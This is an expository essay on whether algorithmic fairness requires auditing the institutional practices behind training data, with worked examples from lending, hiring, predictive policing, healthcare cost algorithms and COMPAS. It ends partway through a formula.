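# Whether fairness in machine learning requires auditing the historical practices that produced training data

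## Training data as a record of past decisions

Machine learning produces computer programs that find their own rules in a collection of examples. Banks use these programs to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The examples usually come from files that an institution kept for its own purposes over many years, and they contain traces of its *historical practice*, meaning the way it made, recorded and justified decisions during that period. Researchers in algorithmic fairness disagree about whether anyone can make a program fair, or judge it fair, without first examining the institution that kept the files.

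### A bank and its loan files

A bank that wants to automate its loan decisions might have ten years of old files. From each file, its engineers extract *features*, recorded facts such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. They also extract a *recorded label*, here "approved" or "denied". A training algorithm starts with a formula that gives each feature a weight, then adjusts the weights until few of the formula's answers differ from the labels. The finished model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves those whose score passes a threshold. If loan officers used to deny people from one district more often than their incomes and debts would explain, a negative weight on that postcode brings the formula's answers closer to the labels, so the algorithm will assign one even though no engineer wrote a rule about postcodes.

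A model trained on past loan decisions predicts what a loan officer would have done, but the bank presumably wanted to know who would repay. Repayment is the *true outcome*, the fact the label is meant to stand for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes models that copy past human judgments from models that predict a target such as repayment. It adds that many models of the second kind are really the first kind "in disguise", because nobody has an objective measure of the target. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) gives hiring, university admissions and content moderation as typical cases where true outcomes are hard to obtain, so developers use past evaluations instead.

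In lending, the label "repaid" reflects past decisions far less than the label "approved" does, but it still reflects some. A bank can see who repaid only among the people its officers approved, and "repaid" itself needs a definition. In credit score data that the US Federal Reserve published, a person counted as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on at least one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection account. Another chapter of the textbook, *Introduction*, points out that lenders made up the concept of "creditworthiness" in order to extend credit successfully, and that it is not a property people have or lack.

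When the training label is a past decision, a model can learn the bias in that decision. US lenders must disclose anonymous records of their mortgage applications and decisions, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how a model trained on past approvals and denials captures the old approval criteria, including their racial bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a similar problem at a British medical school in the 1980s, where a program for sorting applicants learned from the admission files of selectors who had favoured men and people without an immigrant background. Automation does not necessarily make disparities worse, however. *Introduction* cites a 2002 study in which automated underwriting of loans was more accurate and less racially disparate than human underwriting.

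In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin. *Technical bias* comes from the constraints of the technology, and *emergent bias* appears when people use a system. *Pre-existing bias*, in their words as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, "has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places their paper around the time the study of algorithmic bias became an academic field. An engineer with full access to the bank's code would find the effects of pre-existing bias there, but its source is in the branch offices, and this report asks whether fairness requires investigating what happened there.

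### Measuring fairness

Most technical work has focused on the code and the numbers. A *fairness metric* is a statistic that compares a model's predictions or errors between groups, which usually differ in a *protected attribute*, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty fairness measures. The textbook's chapter on metrics, *Classification*, reduces the statistical comparisons between groups to three basic ideas.

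Let A be the applicant's group, Y the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), R the model's score and Ŷ the decision (1 for approval, 0 for denial). P(E | F) is the probability of E among cases where F holds.

- *Demographic parity*: the bank approves the same share of each group. P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b).
- *Equalized odds*: among people who repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who default. P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y=1 and for y=0.
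- *Calibration*: among people with a score of r, a share r repays, whichever group they belong to. P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r, for every score r and every group a.

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome, here repayment. When base rates differ, a calibrated score has to be higher on average in the group that repays more, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. If the groups have equal error rates despite their different base rates, approved applicants in one group are more likely to repay than those in the other.

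Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group a would repay and 50 of 100 in group b, and that the bank approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. This satisfies equalized odds, but the bank approves 72 + 4 = 76 people in group a and 45 + 10 = 55 in group b, which violates demographic parity. Of those approved, 95% repay in group a and 82% in group b. In general, with a true positive rate TPR (the share of repayers approved), a false positive rate FPR (the share of defaulters approved) and a base rate p (the share of applicants who would repay), the share of approved people who repay is TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1−p)). If TPR and FPR are fixed above zero, this share changes with p.

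The best-known version of the result comes from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), written during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The paper replaces equalized odds with the requirement that the average score be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same among people who lack it. It proves that a score can meet both this requirement and calibration only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and can approximately meet both only if one of those conditions approximately holds. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

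The choice of fairness metric affects both profit and error rates. *Classification* compares metrics using the Federal Reserve's credit data on about 174,000 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. A single threshold for everyone earned more profit than equalized odds, which earned more than demographic parity. Under demographic parity, the false positive rate among Black borrowers was over three times the rate among Asian borrowers.

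All of this arithmetic takes Y as given. If Y is an officer's old decision, equalized odds means only that the model matches the officers' decisions equally often for both groups, and the "base rate" is the rate at which officers used to say yes. Calibration is an even weaker safeguard. Ordinary training tends to produce it, so a model can reproduce a prejudiced officer's decisions and be well calibrated to them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a bank whose labels drifted further from the true outcomes. The model's accuracy on those outcomes fell continuously because it had only the biased labels to learn from.

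Demographic parity does not use the label Y, so bad labels cannot corrupt it as a measurement. *Classification* illustrates a different weakness with a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Parity holds, but the carelessly chosen people do worse on the job, and their group acquires a bad record. A lender could do the same with loans, and the resulting record would be the next model's training data.

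### Where an intervention can act

A *fairness intervention* is a change meant to reduce a gap on one of these metrics. Engineers can make it in three places, the first of which is the data. They can give more weight to some old files than to others, or transform the features so that they no longer reveal the applicant's group. Deleting the race column does little, since many features that are each weakly related to race can together predict it well, and the model will use them instead. Isley and colleagues propose keeping the biased labels but replacing opaque features with ones that experts derive from explicit criteria for the quality in question.

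Engineers can also add a constraint or penalty during training so that the algorithm trades some accuracy for a smaller gap between groups. This can give the best performance for a given level of parity, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process. A bank that bought its model from a vendor may have neither. It can still adjust the thresholds, say by approving applicants in group a who score above 0.6 and those in group b who score above 0.5. The usual objection is that the bank is then openly treating applicants differently by group.

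A bank could do any of this without knowing who denied past applications or why. But its engineers would still have to choose a target metric, and the right choice depends on how far the labels can be trusted. Many computer scientists would rather leave that judgment to others. Bian and You strongly disagree with the view, which they report hearing in conversation and in peer review, that mathematical correctness matters far more than societal considerations and that societal considerations are not a computer scientist's job.

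### Auditing outputs, datasets and practices

Suppose the bank's managers once told branch staff to send every application from four postcodes to head office for a second review. The review took two months, and many applicants gave up. Staff marked those applicants' files "withdrawn", and years later the engineers dropped all withdrawn files before training.

An *output audit* tests the model's predictions or decisions, wherever the data came from. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), the most common form in lending is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of a reference group, such as men or non-Hispanic White borrowers. A ratio under 0.8 fails the 80 percent rule. At this bank, the ratio might reveal a gap in approval rates, but it would not reveal the second review.

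A *dataset audit* checks which groups the files cover, what is missing, how often the labels are wrong, and how the groups differ. A careful auditor with the complete files would notice that withdrawals are concentrated in four postcodes. An auditor with only the cleaned training set would see few applicants from those postcodes and could easily attribute this to low demand.

A *practice audit* examines the institution that made the past decisions. Here the auditor would look for the managers' instruction, read the lending manuals and bonus rules, and ask former officers how they dealt with borderline cases. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* describes an older kind of lending in which people applied in person at a bank and individual officers set approvals and prices at their own discretion. Such discretion may leave very little in a file beyond its result. A practice audit also has limits, since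 memos get lost and people remember their own conduct kindly. It cannot measure, on its own, how much the old instruction changes the model's decisions today.

### What "requires" can mean

The claim that fairness requires auditing the practices that produced the data can mean three things. In the *conceptual* sense, history is part of what fairness means, so two models with identical predictions could differ in fairness because of where their data came from. In the *epistemic* sense, fairness may consist entirely of present facts, but nobody can establish those facts without knowing how the institution made its records. In the *practical or legal* sense, a bank should carry out the audit, or is legally required to, whatever fairness consists of.

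Philosophers disagree about whether a model's fairness depends on social history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical measures that fairness requires. He argues from examples in which the groups are people in room A and people in room B, who have no social history. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue instead that when a model works less well for a disadvantaged group because of background injustice, we have reasons to object that would not exist without that injustice.

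Neither position settles whether anyone needs an audit. Someone who agrees with Hedden can still accept the epistemic claim: a bank that checks calibration against its officers' approvals has checked the wrong thing, and it may discover this only by finding out how the label came about. Someone who agrees with Lazar and Stone does need to know some history before calling a model fair. But the history of housing segregation is available in any good library, and it is at least arguable that one bank's old memos would add little to it. (The reply would be that no library book reveals which of this bank's features carry that history.)

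The practical claim is also independent of the other two. A legislator who cares only about present outcomes might still order lenders to examine their past practices, reasoning that regulators cannot test every model and that firms keep better records when they expect an examination. A bank that accepts the epistemic claim about its old files might reasonably decline to audit them if it can get reliable labels more cheaply, such as by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally turn down and seeing who repays.

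## How past practices enter the data

Past practice can affect a dataset in four ways. Earlier decisions may have determined which cases it contains. The people who labeled the cases may have been wrong more often about one group than about another. The institution may have recorded something convenient, such as money spent, instead of what it cared about. Or the records may be complete and correct, and describe real differences between groups that earlier injustice created. Most datasets contain some mixture of these effects, and a check that detects one can easily miss another.

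### Cases that never reached the file

Banks see loan outcomes only for the people they approved. Similarly, employers see job performance only for the people they hired, and courts see reoffending only for the defendants they released. This is the *selective labels problem*, a form of *selection bias* in which an earlier decision determines which cases the data cover.

Suppose 100 people without a credit history apply for loans, and 50 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 30 who impress her, of whom 27 repay. She does not record her impressions, so the training data contain only 30 people without a credit history and a repayment rate of 90%. A model trained on these data will give the next such applicant a score near 0.9, when the right score is 0.5. If the officer had instead approved only her friends, and most of them had defaulted, the model would turn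 down applicants without a credit history, even though half of them would repay. If she had approved nobody, the model would have to extrapolate from applicants who had one. When officers choose differently in different groups, these errors also differ by group, and testing the model on the bank's own records will not reveal them.

Police crime records also depend on where officers patrol. An officer who finds drugs on patrol writes a report, while the same offence on an unpatrolled street may leave no record. In the 2010s, a number of US departments adopted *predictive policing* software, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested one such program on drug crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's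 demographics and combined it with a 2011 national health survey. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors, for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced these patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal across racial groups. The algorithm's only inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes.

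The survey estimates locate drug users at home, and the police may find them somewhere else. HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. A bigger limitation is the choice of drug crime. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) quotes PredPol as saying that it excludes drug offences and traffic citations from its predictions to remove officer bias. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the Oakland study did not involve actual predictions. The study is therefore good evidence of what the algorithm does with records that depend on patrols, but weak evidence of what PredPol's customers received.

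It is also unclear who caused the gap in the records. Many crimes enter a police database because a resident called, and Lum and Isaac accept that residents' reporting habits, which vary with their trust in the police, may be a major source of bias. An auditor who studied only patrol orders would miss this source.

### Feedback from new decisions

Once patrols follow the predictions, the model affects its own future training data. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, then using the enlarged records to make predictions for the following days. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted areas and elsewhere kept widening. The 20% was an assumption, but *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically that a loop can arise even if officers find crime at its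 true rate wherever they go.

One model of predictive policing uses an urn of red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Every day, the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A or λ_B in district B. If the officer finds one, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the district the officer does not visit add no balls to the urn.

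If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. The department could therefore end up sending 95% of its patrols to one of two districts with the same crime rate, and its crime records would appear to justify this.

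If the rates are unequal, the outcome is more extreme. With n_A red and n_B black balls in the urn, the probability that the next new ball is red is

n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B),

so a district's weight depends on its past patrols as well as on its crime. In the long run the district with the higher rate gets every patrol. This happens with probability 1 even when the rates are 10% and 11%.

The correction is to discard some records. If the officer goes to district A 90% of the time, the department should drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in district B. If n is the total number of balls, a new red ball then arrives with probability (n_A/n)·λ_A·(n_B/n) and a new black ball with probability (n_B/n)·λ_B·(n_A/n). The patrol shares are the same in both expressions, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. Ensign and colleagues tried this with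 the Oakland data on two districts where the correct split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%. Under the original urn model, every officer went to the first district, while under the corrected one patrols settled near the right split. The same filter worked on PredPol's algorithm without any change to its code, although the predictions remained noisy.

Residents' calls weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. If the department gives calls and officers' discoveries equal weight, then for the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives the quieter district 46.4% of patrols, when its correct share is 47.6%. That error is small compared with sending the district no patrols at all. But the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Richardson and colleagues cite a Department of Justice estimate that victims report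 less than half of violent crimes to the police. Other research suggests that groups with a lower opinion of the police are less likely to report what they witness.

Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction might fail if discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime rates. The correction also requires knowing how likely the department was to send an officer to each district, which a list of crimes does not show. For old records, someone would have to reconstruct those likelihoods from patrol rosters, if the department kept any.

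### Records from departments under investigation

The urn model assumes honest officers. Richardson and colleagues studied departments where investigators or courts had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. They identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under government investigation or settlements that required reform. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the system. For the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

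In Chicago, the clearest case, a federal investigation of the police covered records from 2011 to 2016 and found unconstitutional conduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. Video and other evidence contradicted officers' written reports, some of which had led to false arrests and convictions. From 2012, the department used versions of its Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The inputs included prior arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, whether or not they led to convictions. When the city released the data in 2017, the list contained 398,684 people, including 56% of Black men under 30 in Chicago.

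Biased arrests probably do not fully explain the list. More than a third of the people on it had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of those people had a high risk score, which their own arrest records cannot explain.

For most of the nine jurisdictions, the study shows only that tainted records were available, not that a vendor used them or that they changed any prediction. Secrecy about the systems prevented a closer look. Still, the study supports the epistemic case for practice audits, because its evidence of misconduct came from federal investigators, courts and monitors who had examined the departments directly. A false police report has a date, a place and an offence code like any other, so an analyst with only the database would have little reason to doubt it.

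These systems are no longer in use. Azavea had sold HunchLab, a competing product, by early 2019. The Markup later examined PredPol's predictions and found, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* summarises, that the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. The Markup attributes the scarcity of independent studies to companies that had not released their raw data.

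Predictive policing is still in use, and *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, calls it one of the most debated strategies shaping US public safety. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that the US Border Patrol analyses people's financial activity and passes the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. If the results of those stops go back into the analysis, it will also have the selective labels problem, because police do not search the cars they don't stop.

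### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Police misconduct can keep real offences out of crime data and add false ones. In New York, some precinct commanders under pressure to show falling crime talked victims out of filing complaints. This causes selection bias if it is more common in some groups' neighbourhoods than in others. Officers also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, which causes *label bias* if the false arrests fall more on one group.

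A label can be wrong without being biased. Richardson and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences from 2005 to 2012. If the police did this equally often for all groups of victims and suspects, the record would understate violence without favouring any group.

Label bias can also arise without dishonesty. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 400 people in each group are suitable for the job. The managers never approve anyone unsuitable, but they recognise 90% of the suitable people in group A and only 60% in group B, perhaps because they know the colleges that group A attended. They label everyone they approve "suitable" and everyone else "unsuitable". Engineers then train a model that copies these labels exactly.

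| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly suitable | 400 | 400 |
| Labelled "suitable" | 360 | 240 |
| Model's errors against the labels | 0 | 0 |
| Truly suitable people the model finds | 90% | 60% |
| Suitable people among those approved | 100% | 100% |
| Suitable people among those rejected | 40 of 640 (6%) | 160 of 760 (21%) |

The model satisfies equalized odds and is perfectly calibrated when measured against the labels. It fails the 80 percent rule because it approves 24% of group B and 36% of group A, a ratio of 0.67. But the company can correctly reply that its records list fewer people in group B as suitable. Following up on the new employees would not expose the mistake, since everyone the company hired from either group is suitable. The difference between the groups is among the people it rejected, whom it never sees work.

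How closely a model copies the managers' decisions depends on its features. Suppose a test score perfectly separates suitable from unsuitable people, and nothing else in the file is related to the applicants' group or to the managers' reasons for overlooking people. The training data contain 800 people with good test scores, 600 of them labelled "suitable". The model gives all 800 a score of 0.75 and, with a threshold of 0.5, approves all of them, so the managers' bias in the labels does not affect its decisions.

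Real hiring files usually contain details that can reintroduce managers' bias. If a file lists each applicant's college, for example, the model can use it to distinguish the people managers recognised from those they overlooked. Engineers who learned from former managers which colleges used to impress them would know to distrust the college feature. A practice audit can supply such information even if it cannot count how many people the managers overlooked.

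### A convenient measure in place of the real one

A label can also be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They obtained its inputs, scores and training target, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

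The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995.

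The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Both comparisons can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include obstacles such as transport, jobs and child care, as well as direct discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. They did not measure how much each cause contributed at the hospital.

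To find out how the bias affected selection, they simulated a fairer choice by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy in both groups. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, aptly describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they attribute the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Changing the target alone had a smaller effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it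 was the number of active chronic conditions. The share under the chronic-conditions model was still nearly double the share under the total-cost model, and the chronic-conditions model was only moderately worse at finding expensive patients.

Human review made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

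The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers could detect this bias and remove most of it without finding out which clinics had undertreated Black patients. They needed to know what the algorithm predicted, and they needed a better measure of illness to compare it with. This is probably the best example of a dataset audit succeeding without a practice audit. But the better measure also reflects past practices. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, compared with 4.94 for White patients), and a patient whose diabetes no doctor has diagnosed has one fewer chronic condition on record. The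 measure may therefore still understate what Black patients need, and an auditor would have to know something about how doctors make diagnoses to suspect this.

### Real differences with an unjust cause

A bank can avoid all these problems by lending to a random sample of applicants, recording their repayments correctly, and using the data only to predict repayment. Its data can still contain the effects of discrimination that happened elsewhere. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of employers who are less willing to hire people with disabilities, which makes it harder for those people to repay loans. A model trained on accurate records of their missed payments then correctly predicts that applicants like them repay less often.

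Better data will not remove this difference, and a larger sample would only help the bank estimate it more precisely. Even a model that satisfied equalized odds would approve a smaller share of disabled applicants, because a smaller share of them would repay. An audit of the bank's practices would probably find nothing wrong, since the discrimination took place at other firms. Whether the bank treats disabled applicants unfairly by using an accurate model is a moral question.

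A real difference between groups can help or hurt the worse-off group, depending on how the prediction is used. In the hospital sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 1.20. An algorithm that predicted illness accurately would therefore select more Black patients for extra care. In lending, by contrast, a higher predicted risk leads to a refusal.

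How a score is used matters, even when the prediction stays the same. Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their chances of finding work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes how women, older people and disabled people systematically got lower scores, which reduced their access to support programmes. Some of those scores may have been accurate, if employers were less likely to hire these people. But if the programmes work, withholding them lowers a person's chances further, and the next year's records will correctly show that fewer of these people found jobs.

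## Why the data alone cannot show which history produced them

In the hiring example, groups A and B each had 1,000 applicants, 400 of them suitable, but managers labelled 360 "suitable" in group A and 240 in group B. An auditor who had only the company's files would not know how many were actually suitable. Managers who judged both groups equally well would have produced the same counts if group B had contained fewer suitable people. The model would overlook suitable people in group B more often in the first case and treat the groups alike in the second, but the auditor could not tell which case this was. This is the strongest argument for the epistemic claim that judging a model requires knowing how the institution made its records.

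### Many possible histories

Let s be the share of a group that is truly suitable, and r the *recognition rate*, the share of those suitable people whom the managers recognise. As long as the managers never approve anyone unsuitable, the share of the group they label "suitable" is s·r. The files therefore give the auditor two equations with four unknowns:

s_A·r_A = 0.36

s_B·r_B = 0.24

Suppose that 40% of group A is suitable and the managers recognise 90% of them. (The auditor does not know this either, but it keeps the table short.) Each of these histories then produces the same 240 labels in group B:

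| Possible history | Suitable people in group B | Recognition rate in group B | Labelled "suitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B is more suitable, and the managers hide it | 48% | 50% | 24% |
| The groups are equal, and the managers are biased | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| The groups differ, and the managers exaggerate it | 32% | 75% | 24% |
| The groups differ, and the managers are even-handed | 26.7% | 90% | 24% |

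A model that copies the labels finds 90% of the suitable people in group A and between 50% and 90% of those in group B, depending on the row. It satisfies equalized odds on the true outcomes only in the last row.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

s_B / s_A = (2/3) / (r_B / r_A).

The groups are equally suitable exactly when the recognition rate in group B is two thirds of the rate in group A. Statisticians would say this ratio is not *identified*, because even an unlimited supply of the data would be compatible with more than one value of it. A million more files would only give more precise estimates of the labelled shares, 0.36 and 0.24. Splitting the files by test score or college does not help by itself, because the labelled share among people with the same score and college is still the product of two unknown numbers.

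Some methods do estimate labelling errors from training data. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) give a hypothetical example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. A model that finds 50% of the positive cases in each group according to the labels finds two thirds of the true positive cases in the group with wrong labels and half in the other. To correct for this, they infer each group's error rates from the training data by assuming that errors are random among people in the same group with the same true outcome.

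In the hiring example, such an assumption might be that everyone with a top test score is suitable and that the managers overlook suitable people at random within each group. If the managers labelled 90% of the top scorers in group A "suitable" and 60% of those in group B, they would have recognised suitable people in each group at those same rates. But the auditor would have to know that a top score means the same thing in both groups, and that the managers were no more likely to recognise top scorers than other suitable people. The auditor cannot learn either from the files, but someone could learn the first by studying the test and the second by studying the managers.

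The argument shows only that the company needs information from outside the files. It could get some by re-examining a sample of the people it turned down, without asking what its managers used to do. An audit of past practices will rarely produce a number like two thirds. If it showed that managers favoured colleges that few people in group B attended, the last row of the table would become hard to believe, but the auditor would still have to choose among the other rows.

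### Two assumptions about qualities nobody can observe

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, give a general version of the problem using three "spaces". The *construct space* contains the qualities the decision-maker wants to judge, such as a college applicant's potential. The *observed space* contains measurements, such as exam marks, and the *decision space* contains the results. Each space has a distance that represents how much two people differ for the purpose at hand. They define a procedure as fair if people who are close in the construct space are also close in the decision space.

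Since nobody can observe the construct space, anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about it. One such assumption, called *what you see is what you get*, is that measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most a small amount ε. In symbols, |d(p,q) − d′(p′,q′)| ≤ ε, where p and q are two people's real qualities, p′ and q′ are their records, d is the distance between their qualities, and d′ is the distance between their records. If this holds, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly.

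The other option is to assume that *we're all equal*, meaning that every group has nearly the same distribution of qualities in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues measure the difference between two groups with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make their distribution match the other's. If this distance is small for every pair of groups, a college can avoid discrimination by giving all groups the same distribution of decisions.

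For the hiring files, the first assumption makes 360 and 240 accurate counts. The second makes the recognition rate in group B two thirds of the rate in group A. An auditor who picks the wrong assumption will do harm. If the groups are alike, trusting the files passes the managers' bias on to the model. If the groups differ and the managers also exaggerated the difference, as in the third row of the table, equal approval rates would be unfair to group A, whose members would, as a group, get worse decisions than less qualified people in group B. Friedler and colleagues note that biased measurement does not imply that the groups are equal. People tend to assume both because they have no way to check whether the groups differ.

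Evidence for either assumption has to come from outside the data. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, a US college admissions test, which found that its verbal questions work differently for African-American students. That finding came from studying the test itself, and it is a reason to distrust the "what you see is what you get" assumption for SAT scores.

But part of the choice is a value judgment that evidence cannot settle. On a second reading of "we're all equal", the groups differ because of things outside people's control, such as the local school, and the college should decide as if they did not differ. A college might care about an applicant's achievement at the time of admission or about the potential they had at birth, and auditing its old admissions practices could not show which it should reward. The identification argument applies only after someone has decided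 what the true outcome is.

### Metrics that take the labels for granted

Choosing a fairness metric often implicitly commits an auditor to one of these assumptions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* sorts metrics using a test developed with EU equality law in mind. A metric is *bias preserving* if a model that reproduced every label exactly would always satisfy it, and *bias transforming* otherwise. Equalized odds is bias preserving because such a model makes no errors in any group. Calibration is also bias preserving. Demographic parity is bias transforming because such a model violates it whenever the recorded rates differ between groups.

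Wachter and colleagues count 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of those qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute. A model that copied the managers perfectly would also have perfect accuracy, since accuracy is usually just the rate of agreement with the labels, as Cooper and Abrams (2021) point out in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*.

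Wachter and colleagues open with a case from England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented final school exams and the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm fitted each school's grades to its past results, and it reproduced those results well. It also capped the grades of strong students at schools with weak results, who were disproportionately poorer or from ethnic minorities.

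The name "bias preserving" is slightly misleading, because these metrics preserve whatever is in the labels, and if the managers were even-handed, that is what the company should want. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics because they force someone to decide openly which differences between groups are acceptable. That is a good reason to use them, but the decision doesn't establish whether the managers were even-handed. Demographic parity compares 36% with 24% in every row of the table. Wachter and colleagues concede in a footnote that racist hiring may be indistinguishable from wider inequality, such as poorer educational opportunities. They also warn that a lender that enforced demographic parity blindly could give loans to people who cannot repay them, and so bankrupt more people in the group it meant to help.

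### COMPAS and unrecorded crime

The best-known dispute about a fairness metric involved a label with this problem. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the COMPAS risk tool, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Among those they did rearrest, it had rated white defendants low risk more often. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Critics replied that unequal error rates do not demonstrate bias and that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that the police rearrested defendants with the same score at similar rates, whatever their race. Kleinberg and colleagues, among others, then proved that an imperfect tool cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates when rearrest rates differ between groups.

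Both sides counted errors against rearrests, although the danger to the public comes from reoffending. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how the conclusions would change if the police had missed some crimes. Their *sensitivity analysis* works out how large an error in the data would have to be to overturn a result. They assume that the police never arrest anyone for a crime that person did not commit, and that the records are complete for Black defendants, though they admit that both assumptions are implausible. The second matters less than it seems to, because one can read the analysis as describing how much more reoffending goes unrecorded among white defendants than among Black defendants.

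Let α be the share of white defendants who reoffended without a rearrest, and α₁ the share who did so and whom COMPAS had rated high risk. Among white defendants without a rearrest, let p₀₁ be those rated high risk and p₀₀ those rated low risk, both as shares of all white defendants. The recorded false positive rate is p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁). The true one is

(p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α),

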